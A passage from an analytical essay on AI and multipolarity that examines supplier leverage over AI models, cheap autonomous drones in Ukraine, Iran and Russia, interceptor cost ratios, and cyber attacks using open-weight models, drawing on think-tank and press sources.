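cost = harm per month × (months until replacement − months until harm begins)

Suppose a holder denies a leader new machines. The harm begins after 12 months and lasts until the leader has built a substitute, 60 months after the denial. The leader responds by switching off its models, which hurts the holder immediately but only for the six months it needs to move its work to open models. If the harm on each side is 10 units a month, the leader loses 480 units in total and the holder loses 60. But the leader loses nothing in the first 12 months, and its losses do not match the holder's until month 18. These numbers are invented and leave out tariffs and troops, but they illustrate why a denial that takes effect slowly can be valuable in a negotiation over long-term access and nearly useless in a war or a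 sudden crisis.

A leading state can also shorten the time it needs to replace a supplier. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and China is spending heavily on developing its own lithography machines. Each new chip factory outside Taiwan reduces Taiwan's leverage, although a factory takes years to build and may still need machines from ASML. Suppliers that frequently threaten to cut off access give the leading state more reason to hurry.

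A different response is to make access to the best models less important. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht suggests looking for bottlenecks between AI progress and its real-world effects, which widens the search beyond chip manufacturing. However, successful adoption can deepen dependence, because a ministry that has rebuilt its work around an American model loses more if access is cut off than one that hardly uses it.

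The harm from a cut-off depends on what the user can switch to. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* contrasts a future in which the leading models widen their lead, which would give the United States great insight and leverage, with one in which open models stay competitive and less is at stake. In June 2026, users who lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Anthropic model the same day. If the directive had covered every American model, they would have had to choose between European models and Chinese open ones.

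### What dependence does to a claim to be a pole

A state can reasonably be considered independent enough to be a pole in AI if, after a supplier cut it off, it could keep fighting long enough to find a replacement or force the supplier to relent. Requiring it to make everything at home would leave no poles, since even the United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. The United States could run its existing data centres for years, and it has many ways to retaliate. China has been under chip controls for several years and still trains its own models, though with some help from smuggled chips and distillation.

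For other states, a supplier's control depends heavily on where the model runs. An army that reaches a hosted American model over the internet would lose access on the first day of a war that Washington opposed. If it has a licensed copy on its own isolated network, the supplier cannot switch it off remotely. Anthropic could not do so even to the Pentagon. A legal order could still end the licence and stop updates, though a government at war might ignore the licence.

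A stored model falls behind the frontier, but only slightly during a short war. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model would fall about 1.5 points further behind during a campaign as long as the 38-day one against Iran. In a three-year war it would fall 42 points further behind, and the army would also have to replace worn-out chips. A stored model therefore gives a state independence for weeks or months, which may be enough to deter an attack or survive a crisis. To sustain a long war against the wishes of both leading states, a state would need its own supply of new models and chips, which no middle power has today.

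The effect of dependence also varies with the enemy. Many European armies run partly on American software. Such an army may be formidable against Russia as long as Washington supports the war. Russia then has to plan around that army and judge whether Washington would keep the software running. If the army cannot fight without that software, the United States is the pole and the army adds to American power.

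## How cheap autonomy gives smaller states asymmetric capabilities

An army that plans its operations with American software may still own weapons that no foreign supplier can switch off, such as drones that run tracking software on board. These drones can give a smaller state an asymmetric capability, which is a weapon or method that lets a weaker side harm a stronger one without matching its forces.

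### From commercial parts to guided weapons

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Workshops assemble them largely from commercial parts, and the same aircraft can carry a bomb, a sensor or a radio relay. Ukrainian companies sell autonomy as a separate module that fits many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The module is a compact chip with software and sometimes its own camera.

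The models on these chips are tiny compared with frontier models. Developers often start from free object-recognition software and train it on small sets of battlefield pictures. A model that only has to find and follow vehicles needs little computing power, so the American lead in compute matters much less here than for general models.

Developing such software is also cheap. Ukrainian defence technology companies raised about $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments in AI and software, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026). The true figure is probably higher, because companies keep some deals secret and the state also places large orders. American private investment in AI that year was more than 2,000 times the reported Ukrainian figure.

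Combat supplies data for better versions. Drones film their targets, and the military lets companies train models on selected data from the defence ministry's collection in a protected environment. Russian troops respond by changing their camouflage and decoys, so developers have to keep retraining the models. An army that is fighting therefore has an advantage in developing them over richer armies that are not. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software.

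Designs also spread between countries. Iran developed its Shahed attack drones partly by reverse-engineering Israeli aircraft with roots in a West German model, according to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*. Russia makes its own version, and wreckage in the United Arab Emirates suggests that Iran fired a Russian-made one in March 2026. The United States has also copied the Shahed, and bne IntelliNews' *Iran's low cost-to-kill missile capacity gives it the upper hand* puts the price of its version, LUCAS, at $35,000.

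### What AI adds and what people still decide

A drone's weak point is its radio link to the pilot. If jamming, hills or distance break the link, most drones crash or drift off course. AI can take over part of the pilot's work when the link breaks. Usually, the pilot picks a target, and the software locks onto it, tracks it on camera and steers the drone towards it. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian drones fly the last few hundred metres this way. Other software helps drones navigate without satellite signals.

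Estimates of how much autonomous navigation improves drone hit rates differ widely. CSIS found that it raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a rise from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate. Using the midpoint of each range, AI cuts that number from 6.7 to 1.3 in CSIS's figures, but only from 2.5 to 1.25 in Kirichenko's.

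The difference affects how much an army should pay for the software. If a drone costs P without AI, the module adds a to the price, and the probability of a hit rises from p₀ to p₁, then the module lowers the cost per hit when

a < P × (p₁/p₀ − 1)

CSIS's midpoints imply that a module is worth buying at up to four times the price of the drone, while Kirichenko's imply a limit equal to the drone's price. CSIS's figures rest partly on interviews with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and results in the field depend on weather, jamming and the target.

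Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Some trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands without radio. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and their regional allies already use these drones, as Kasapoğlu describes in *Between Attrition and Adaptation*, a Hudson Institute study.

People still choose the targets in nearly all cases. By mid-2026 no army had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission alone, from planning the route to choosing what to strike, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same paper calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with that finding. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the present stage "task-level autonomy". An FPV strike still takes three to six people, so AI has freed up fewer soldiers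 than Ukraine hopes it eventually will.

Ground robots are catching up with aircraft in autonomy. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on land. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that a robot drove 19 kilometres by itself on a supply mission near Kharkiv in October 2026. Five weeks later, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) described another unit's test as the world's first mission by an AI-controlled ground robot. Such claims depend heavily on definitions, but both missions used software that was scarcely available for ground robots 18 months earlier.

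Human control may soon decrease. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

### Ukraine's output and exports

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and an estimated four to five million in 2025, according to Army Technology. In January 2026 its deputy defence minister announced a plan to build more than seven million that year. Officials later claimed a capacity of ten million a year and a plan to double it, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Actual output may be lower if factories lack the money, parts or workers to run at full capacity.

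Most of these drones may have no AI on board. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's production. The share has probably grown since, but it seems to have still been modest in 2025. The government claimed 819,737 successful drone strikes that year, or one for every five or six drones produced, which is closer to the hit rate CSIS gives for drones without AI than to its rate for drones with AI. The comparison is rough because many drones scout or carry supplies, and others were still in storage at the end of the year.

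Ukrainian designs have largely replaced foreign ones among newly approved weapons. They made up 892 of the 1,000 models the defence ministry authorised in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year*. Their share in 2025 was about 70 percent. The ministry also counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use at the front, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*.

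Ukraine is also strong in command software. Its Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians, and tracks which drones are flying where. Ukraine needs this because it uses about 400 types of drone. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon into "one single network", unlike the fragmented American systems. CSIS judges that America's Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and is less suited to coordinating thousands of drones. The United States leads China in proven command software, but it does not lead Ukraine in every part of it.

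The war with Iran turned Ukraine into a supplier to stronger and richer states. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the Pentagon and at least one Gulf government were in talks to buy Ukrainian interceptor drones in March 2026. The United States has also reportedly installed Sky Map, a Ukrainian system that tracks threats with radar and more than 10,000 acoustic sensors, at an air base in Saudi Arabia (Ukraine’s Arms Monitor, *Unmanned Tech Brief*). In return for interceptors, Zelenskyy asked for American Patriot missiles, which Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles and cannot make itself.

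### What it costs to stop a drone

Suppose an attacker spends a budget A on drones that cost c each, which buys A/c of them. A defender who fires m interceptors at each drone, at a price of d, must spend m × d × A/c to stop them all. If the defender's budget is B, the defender runs out first when

m × d / c > B / A

The left side is the cost of stopping a drone divided by the cost of launching one, and the right side is the defender's wealth divided by the attacker's.

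The war between the United States and Iran provides only rough prices. Estimates for a Shahed drone range from $20,000 to about $80,000, and they are unscientific. According to Phenomenal World (2026), one analyst arrived at the high figure by inspecting the parts of a captured drone. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that American protocol for several other air-defence missiles is to fire at least two at each drone, and the table assumes the same for Patriots. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000 and, by official Ukrainian figures, succeed more than 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, stopping each Shahed takes an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, interceptors.

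| Defence | Cost per Shahed stopped | m × d / c if a Shahed costs $20,000 | If it costs $35,000 | If it costs $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriots at $4 million | $8 million | 400 | 229 | 100 |
| Ukrainian interceptors at $3,000 | $5,000 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

With Patriots alone, the United States would have to outspend Iran by more than 200 to 1 to stop its Shahed drones. The $95 billion that the Trump administration requested for munitions of all kinds in fiscal year 2027 would buy enough Patriots to stop about 12,000 Shaheds, which would cost Iran about $415 million at $35,000 each. With Ukrainian interceptors, the defender spends $1 for every $7 the attacker spends.

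Actual defences fall between these cases, because armed forces also use guns, aircraft and cheaper missiles. The head of an American drone company, quoted in The News' *Iran’s drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down*, put the ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost at 10 to 1 at best and perhaps 60 or 70 to 1. Costs also depend heavily on how well crews are trained to save expensive missiles. Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were astonished to see air defences "firing thoughtlessly", according to a commentary for the London institute RUSI.

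The formula leaves out what the drone would have destroyed. Firing $8 million of missiles at a $35,000 drone makes sense if the drone is about to hit a refinery, as long as missiles remain for the next attack. The formula is also a poor guide to attacks with ballistic missiles, which are far more expensive than drones. JINSA's *Burn Rate*, an American study of the 12-day war of June 2025, estimates that Iran's missile strikes cost it $1.1–6.6 billion, while the interceptors fired at them cost the United States and Israel about $1.5 billion. The ratio of interceptor costs to missile costs was therefore between 0.2 and 1.4.

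Production is often a tighter limit than money. Ukraine delivered almost 950 interceptor drones a day in December 2025. At a 60 percent success rate, those could stop about 570 Shaheds a day, more than three times Russia's average daily launches that October, but only if the interceptors were in the right place. Patriot missiles are much harder to replace. Coalition forces fired more than 800 in the first three days of the Iran war, by Zelenskyy's count, and US stocks later fell below 1,000, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*.

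AI helps the defender too. Ukraine is buying 8,000 Octopus interceptors, which steer themselves onto a Shahed drone in the final approach. Countries without Ukraine's experience are trying to catch up. In *Iran war's new defence lesson*, Stephen N R describes countries from the United States to India racing to build interceptors for about $5,000 each.

### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

According to CSIS, Iran launched 1,422 drones at the United Arab Emirates in the first eight days of March 2026, 66 percent of those it launched at the Gulf states, which implies a total of about 2,150. At the prices above, the drones cost between $43 million and $172 million in all. Firing two Patriots at each one would have taken 4,300 missiles, over four times as many as the United States later had left.

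The attacks used up interceptor stocks that take years to rebuild. Bahrain may have fired 87 percent of its Patriots and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent, according to JINSA estimates reported by Fox News. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) linked the July pause in fighting to Pentagon warnings about shrinking stocks. In March, CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* had found that the United States had enough munitions for this war but was taking risks in Ukraine and the western Pacific.

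Militarily, however, Iran achieved much less than these numbers suggest. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates that the coalition intercepted up to 90 percent of the missiles and drones fired at American bases. The rest did between $4 billion and $9.4 billion of damage, but CSIS found little evidence that they restricted US operations. By the tenth day, American attacks on launch sites had helped cut Iran's drone launches by 83 percent. Kasapoğlu warns that this does not mean 83 percent of Iran's drones were destroyed, since crews may have been hiding or saving them. Iran can launch a Shahed from a simple rail on a pickup truck, and Kasapoğlu expects it to rebuild its drone force within months.

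Iran's greatest success was at sea. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, make the strongest case that a weaker state imposed its will. They argue that Iran spent two decades preparing to survive the loss of its leaders, spread the harm of war to the Gulf states and close the Strait of Hormuz, which once carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. It then negotiated from a stronger position than before the war. The claim that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace" has been weaker since July, when the United States resumed its blockade of Iranian ports. But Stephen N R's *Hormuz turns into war zone* reports that 15 ships have been hit in the strait despite American protection. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that the United States has also lost 69 drones since February, including about a quarter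 of its Reaper fleet, at more than $20 million per aircraft.

Very little of this depended on AI. Crews program a Shahed's destination before launch, and it flies there by satellite and inertial navigation. Much of Iran's leverage comes from its position beside a narrow strait, which no other country can copy by buying drones. AI did help with targeting, but the known help came from abroad. The Chinese company MizarVision published AI-tagged satellite images of American military sites during the war. Iran is therefore good evidence for the power of cheap precision weapons but weak evidence that AI itself strengthens small states.

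### Israel, Turkey, North Korea and Taiwan

Israel has some of the most advanced military AI outside the two leading countries, including the target-selection systems Gospel and Lavender, but it is short of interceptors. In the June 2025 war, American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, and 80 naval SM-3s. Kasapoğlu estimates that these made up 70 percent of all the air- and missile-defence interceptors used in that war. In 2026 Israel showed signs of rationing, such as letting some cluster munitions through to save its better interceptors. Despite its advanced AI, Israel could not defend itself for long against an enemy like Iran without the United States.

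Turkey matters most as an exporter. Its Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven aircraft that drops small guided bombs, helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in 2020, and countries on several continents have since bought it. Operators on the ground fly it and release its weapons, so its export spreads cheap air power more than autonomy. A smaller Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, may have operated with more autonomy. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that such drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya and could operate without a data link to an operator, but the experts did not establish that any drone had selected its own target there.

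North Korea's state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting attack drones in 2025 and said they were equipped with AI, a claim nobody outside the country has been able to test. North Korean troops gained experience of drone warfare while fighting for Russia, and the country has helped Iran's missile programme with valves, electronics and testing equipment. Other governments plan around North Korea mainly because of its nuclear weapons, which it had long before it showed any military AI.

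Taiwan, by contrast, makes most of the world's advanced chips but built only about 10,000 drones in 2024. Its government wants to be able to build 180,000 a year by 2028, which is fewer than Ukraine claims it can build in a week. Taiwan is trying to avoid Chinese parts, which makes each drone more expensive. It also cannot simply copy Ukraine's methods, because short-range FPV drones are of little use against ships far out in the strait, and a blockade could stop the kind of foreign deliveries that Ukraine relies on.

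*Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers*, a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, observed that middle powers usually have more capital than labour. Machines that replace soldiers should suit such countries, including Taiwan and South Korea. But Ukraine built its drone force under attack and Iran built its own under sanctions, and wealthier countries at peace have moved more slowly.

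### Who buys armed drones

*Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022) tracks the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. After China entered the export market around 2011, non-democracies became more likely than democracies to seek them. The United States had been reluctant to sell armed drones, but its restraint did less to limit the number of owners once buyers could turn to China. In a later dataset from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Turkey accounts for roughly two-thirds of armed-drone sales since 2018 and China for most of the rest.

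These figures are evidence against a purely bipolar arms market, since the largest seller by number of deals is neither the United States nor China. They are less informative about AI because the datasets mostly track larger military drones. They miss commercial quadcopters that soldiers have fitted with grenades, as well as software that can make an ordinary drone self-guiding and that suppliers can send as a file.

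### Cyber attacks with free models

Cyber operations offer smaller states a second cheap way to gain asymmetric capabilities. A state can download an open-weight model and use it to attack foreign networks without a supplier's permission. In official British and American tests, one such model, Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

A success rate of one in ten is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because software can try again cheaply. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

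1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65 percent for ten attempts and 90 percent for 22. In reality a defender who notices the first attempt can block the others, and a method that fails once may fail every time. Repetition therefore works best against many poorly defended networks, such as those of hospitals and small companies, and worst against a single well-guarded military one.

North Korea used cyber attacks to reach far beyond its region before such models existed. The FBI held it responsible for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and there is no public evidence that AI was essential to the operation. AI could let countries with fewer trained hackers attempt similar attacks. But smaller states are also easier targets, since they have fewer defenders and less access to the best American models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*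 (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their security and argues that they are stronger working together. A cyber attack can steal money or interrupt a service, but its effects usually last only until the victim repairs its systems, and it cannot hold territory.

### Foreign parts and the response of stronger states

Cheap drones still depend on parts from other countries. By Kasapoğlu's figures, China supplies more than 60 percent of the electronics in Iran's Shaheds, along with batteries, optics and navigation modules. Many of these parts originate in the United States, Europe or Japan and reach Iran through Chinese traders, so China is partly a manufacturer and partly a route around sanctions. Ukraine also depends on Chinese parts, but Beijing has banned the sale of key drone and electronic components to it. Ukrainian production grew despite the ban, which suggests that traders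 can evade Chinese controls much as they evade American ones. A stricter ban would still hurt production, especially if it covered many types of component at once.

Ukraine also depends on foreign money. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine put its defence needs for 2026 at $120 billion and expected to cover half from its own budget and EU loans, with the other half coming from outside. Britain alone promised at least 120,000 drones for the year, according to Rozouvan's *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026*. These add little to Ukraine's own output in number, but they include thousands of long-range aircraft that cost far more than an FPV drone.

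Stronger states can also adopt cheap weapons. Lockheed Martin has announced a cheaper Patriot interceptor (Sampson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin announces cheaper Patriot interceptor missile*), and the Pentagon has agreed to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. If the United States could stop and launch drones as cheaply as Iran, its larger budget would again be an advantage. In *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, Boot urges Washington to buy fewer crewed aircraft and ships and, with Ukraine's help, far more cheap drones. *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) warns against rushing into a strategy built on drones. Iran's ballistic missiles are one reason for caution, since a $3,000 interceptor cannot stop them.

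The weaker side also adapts. Iran's newer Hadid-110 drone has a jet engine and flies about three times as fast as a standard Shahed, which makes it much harder for small propeller-driven interceptors to catch. It presumably also costs more, so improvements like this reduce Iran's price advantage.

### Denying victory and winning

Cheap autonomous weapons have so far been better at stopping an enemy from succeeding than at helping their users succeed. Ukrainian officials describe drones as the basis of "asymmetric defence" and claim a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Millions of drones for the front line*. Russian troops risk heavy losses when they advance through such a zone, but Ukrainian troops trying to retake land face the same risk from Russian drones. In the Strait of Hormuz, Iran can make passage dangerous and the United States can block Iran's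 ports, but neither has secured free use of the strait.

This affects whether any of these states counts as a pole.

| State | Main outside dependence | Reach | Effect on great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Western money, foreign parts | Mostly its own war; exports to the Gulf | Blocks Russian advances; supplies ideas and equipment to the US |
| Iran | Chinese electronics and chemicals | The Middle East, and world energy prices | Ties down US ships and uses up US interceptors |
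| Israel | American interceptors | The Middle East | Fights alongside the US |
| Turkey | Some foreign components | Drone customers on several continents | Limited |
| North Korea | Russia and China | Long-range missiles and cyber theft | Large, mainly because of nuclear weapons |
| Taiwan | American arms | Its own coast | Large, mainly because of its location and chips |

The testable version of Bego's multipolar claim is that some country can equip its forces with AI that neither the United States nor China can withhold. Ukraine comes closest to meeting this standard. It does so for its drones' onboard software and for Delta, but not for the electronics that run them or the money that pays for them. Ukraine would meet the standard more fully if it could keep up production through a complete Chinese embargo and a long break in Western aid.

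Iran has had the largest effect on the decisions of a great power. The United States has sent a third aircraft carrier to the region, and Park considers depleted US stocks a risk to the country's readiness for war with China in the western Pacific. Patriot interceptors fired over the Gulf can't be used to defend Taiwan, and replacing them will take years. Iran has thus changed the military balance between the two leading powers, even though China doesn't have to plan its own forces around an Iranian threat.

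## Where Russia fits

Iran disrupted American plans with cheap drones and its position beside a narrow strait. Russia has much more combat experience with drones than Iran, and both the United States and China have to plan around its nuclear arsenal. But Russia has very little of the compute that puts those two countries ahead in AI.

### Little compute and borrowed models

Russia makes no advanced chips and cannot legally buy Nvidia's best ones, so its supercomputers run on outdated processors, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), a translation of a Reuters report. The government aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, the output of about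 1,000 H100 chips at the low precision common in AI, or about 15,000 at the high precision used to rank supercomputers. Even the larger figure is only 0.1 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents the world had in January 2026, and that total is still growing.

The target may leave out chips that companies buy quietly. CSIS cites reports from 2024 that Indian firms had shipped Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 10,000 chips, which is close to the generous reading of the 2030 target but less than 2 percent of the number smugglers are thought to have brought into China.

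Russia also has to protect its computers from attack. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to two of the country's main AI developers, the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). A month later President Vladimir Putin said shortages of electricity and complex components were bottlenecks for advanced models, and proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 (Vesti.ru's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ*).

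No Russian model appears on the 2025 list of notable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Sber's GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of tokens on its cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek together processed 35 percent, and an open model from OpenAI 7.5 percent. CSIS found that military developers also adapt foreign open-weight models. Putin insists that defence must rely only on domestic AI, which is consistent with this practice only if a modified foreign model counts as Russian.

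One Russian expert sees Russia in a better position. In the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol*, Chernovol calls generative AI an American and Chinese duopoly but argues that Russia can claim to be a "secondary AI power", based on how many AI clusters its cloud providers have. This is weak support because it ignores the clusters' size.

Putin once said that a country with a monopoly in AI would rule the world. In November 2026 he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and that people and autonomous systems have to work together (RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026)). This view is convenient for a country without such models, but it also fairly describes how Russia fights.

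### A separate branch for drones

Unmanned systems now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Much of the software that connects them to artillery came from civilian engineers and volunteers. Their Glaz/Groza program, for example, links drone operators directly to gun crews and automates fire correction. It has a narrower role than America's Maven or Ukraine's Delta.

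Volunteers also ran many of the first drone schools. In August 2024 the defence ministry copied their methods in a new centre called Rubicon, which fights, trains other units and tests equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that the centre grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, and that this rapid growth lowered the quality of recruits and strained supplies.

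Russia then made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. The branch officially began work in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) identifies eight brigades with a known chain of command, six serving with regional groupings of troops and two in a central reserve. By comparison, the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet operational.

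The results are harder to establish. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov claimed the new troops are three times as effective as conventional units (Sputnik, *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units*, 2026). Even if that is accurate, selection may explain part of the difference, since Rubicon absorbed some of the best volunteer units. The ministry also claims drone deliveries have more than doubled since 2025 (Sputnik, *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026), but Russia has not published a reliable total to compare with Ukraine's. A separate Russian plan for 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030 covers larger drones, and Russia presents it mainly as civilian policy.

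### AI found in Russian weapons

| System | AI function | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, standard | Follows a target the operator has picked, even after jamming | Large-scale use in combat | Documented |
| Molniya without antennas | Picks a target near a programmed destination | Wreckage and code | Probable |
| V2U | Searches for and picks targets | Recovered computer and software | Probable |
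| V2U in groups | Keeps formation by sight | Images and observed flights | Inferred |
| Shahed, MS series | Compares camera images with stored targets | Recovered camera and computer | Hardware documented, performance unknown |
| Lancet | Steers itself in the final approach | Maker's statements, one operator's account | Disputed |
| Kronshtadt swarms | Share out tasks among up to ten drones | Company presentations | Claimed only |

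The simplest function, basic machine vision, is the most widespread. Molniya is a foam and plywood aircraft that volunteers designed in garages and the state then put into mass production. CSIS reports that all mass-produced versions have basic machine vision, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025. At that rate, Russia would use up 10,000 drones, the size of Ukraine's first large order of AI-enhanced drones, in less than five months. A basic Molniya initially cost about $300. The more sophisticated Lancet costs about $50,000, and Russia launched only about 400 of them in September.

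V2U is a small attack drone that can find its own targets. Examples that Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had a modem, so an operator could still have intervened. Those recovered that October and November had no modem but did have a computer and a trained image-recognition network, which is good evidence that software chose the targets. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise one another by marks painted on their wings, but presents this as an inference.

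In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets without human help. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian experts concluded that the drone responsible had picked its final target by itself. Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that attacked the station sent no radio signals. The code showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack.

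The experts work for one side in the war. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but reporters photographed the computers inside two others. An operator appears to have programmed the drones to fly to the petrol station, where the software may have chosen a propane tank as the target. The operator's role helps reconcile the case with CSIS's finding that no army had fielded a drone that plans and carries out a whole mission alone.

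Claims about more expensive Russian systems are less well supported. A Lancet operator described an AI assistant called "Ira" that takes over near the target. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer also uses to spot fires and faults in energy infrastructure. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one supposedly autonomous Lancet strike thought a person was steering. Kronshtadt, another manufacturer, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign of them in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

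### American parts through Chinese traders

Many of these weapons contain the same small American computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. It was in the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drones, in a Shahed shot down in June 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, 2025), and in a new missile (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, 2026). Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

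CSIS examined 705 parts from Russian drones that could support AI. US-based companies made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all parts. The data come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which publishes them partly to persuade other governments to tighten export controls. The data also leave out motors and batteries, many of which are Chinese.

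Russia often buys parts from sellers other than their manufacturers. According to CSIS, China and Hong Kong are now the main route for Western electronics into Russia. TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Turkey. American investigators estimate that $17 million worth got through in 2023. That sum would buy 34,000 drone computers at an assumed $500 each, or fewer than 600 H100s at $30,000 each. Smuggling on this scale can therefore equip a large drone force but cannot support a frontier model.

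Iran provided expertise that helped Russia start making its own Shahed drones. The two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025, and CSIS thinks drone technology and combat experience now flow in both directions. North Korea has sent soldiers, shells and missiles that help Russia keep fighting, but it has no advanced chip industry that could supply Russian AI.

### A junior partner of China?

Russia can count as a junior partner in a Chinese bloc, a regional power that disrupts the plans of others, or a third pole because of its nuclear weapons.

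The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* supports the view that Russia is China's junior partner. Sber hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but it has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026). If Beijing closed the trade routes and stopped selling motors and batteries, Russian drone production would probably fall within months. Traders in Turkey, India and elsewhere could supply the drones' small computers more easily than bulk parts such as motors and batteries. Beijing could not take back the open-weight models that Russian developers already have.

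China therefore has great influence over how much Russia can build, but there is little evidence that it decides how Russia uses what it builds. China has called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few restrictions as possible. Russia can also offer China recent experience of a major war, which China lacks. Officials of the two countries discussed military uses of AI in early 2024, but talks are weak evidence that the two act as a bloc. Shared command software or joint targeting in a real operation would be much better evidence.

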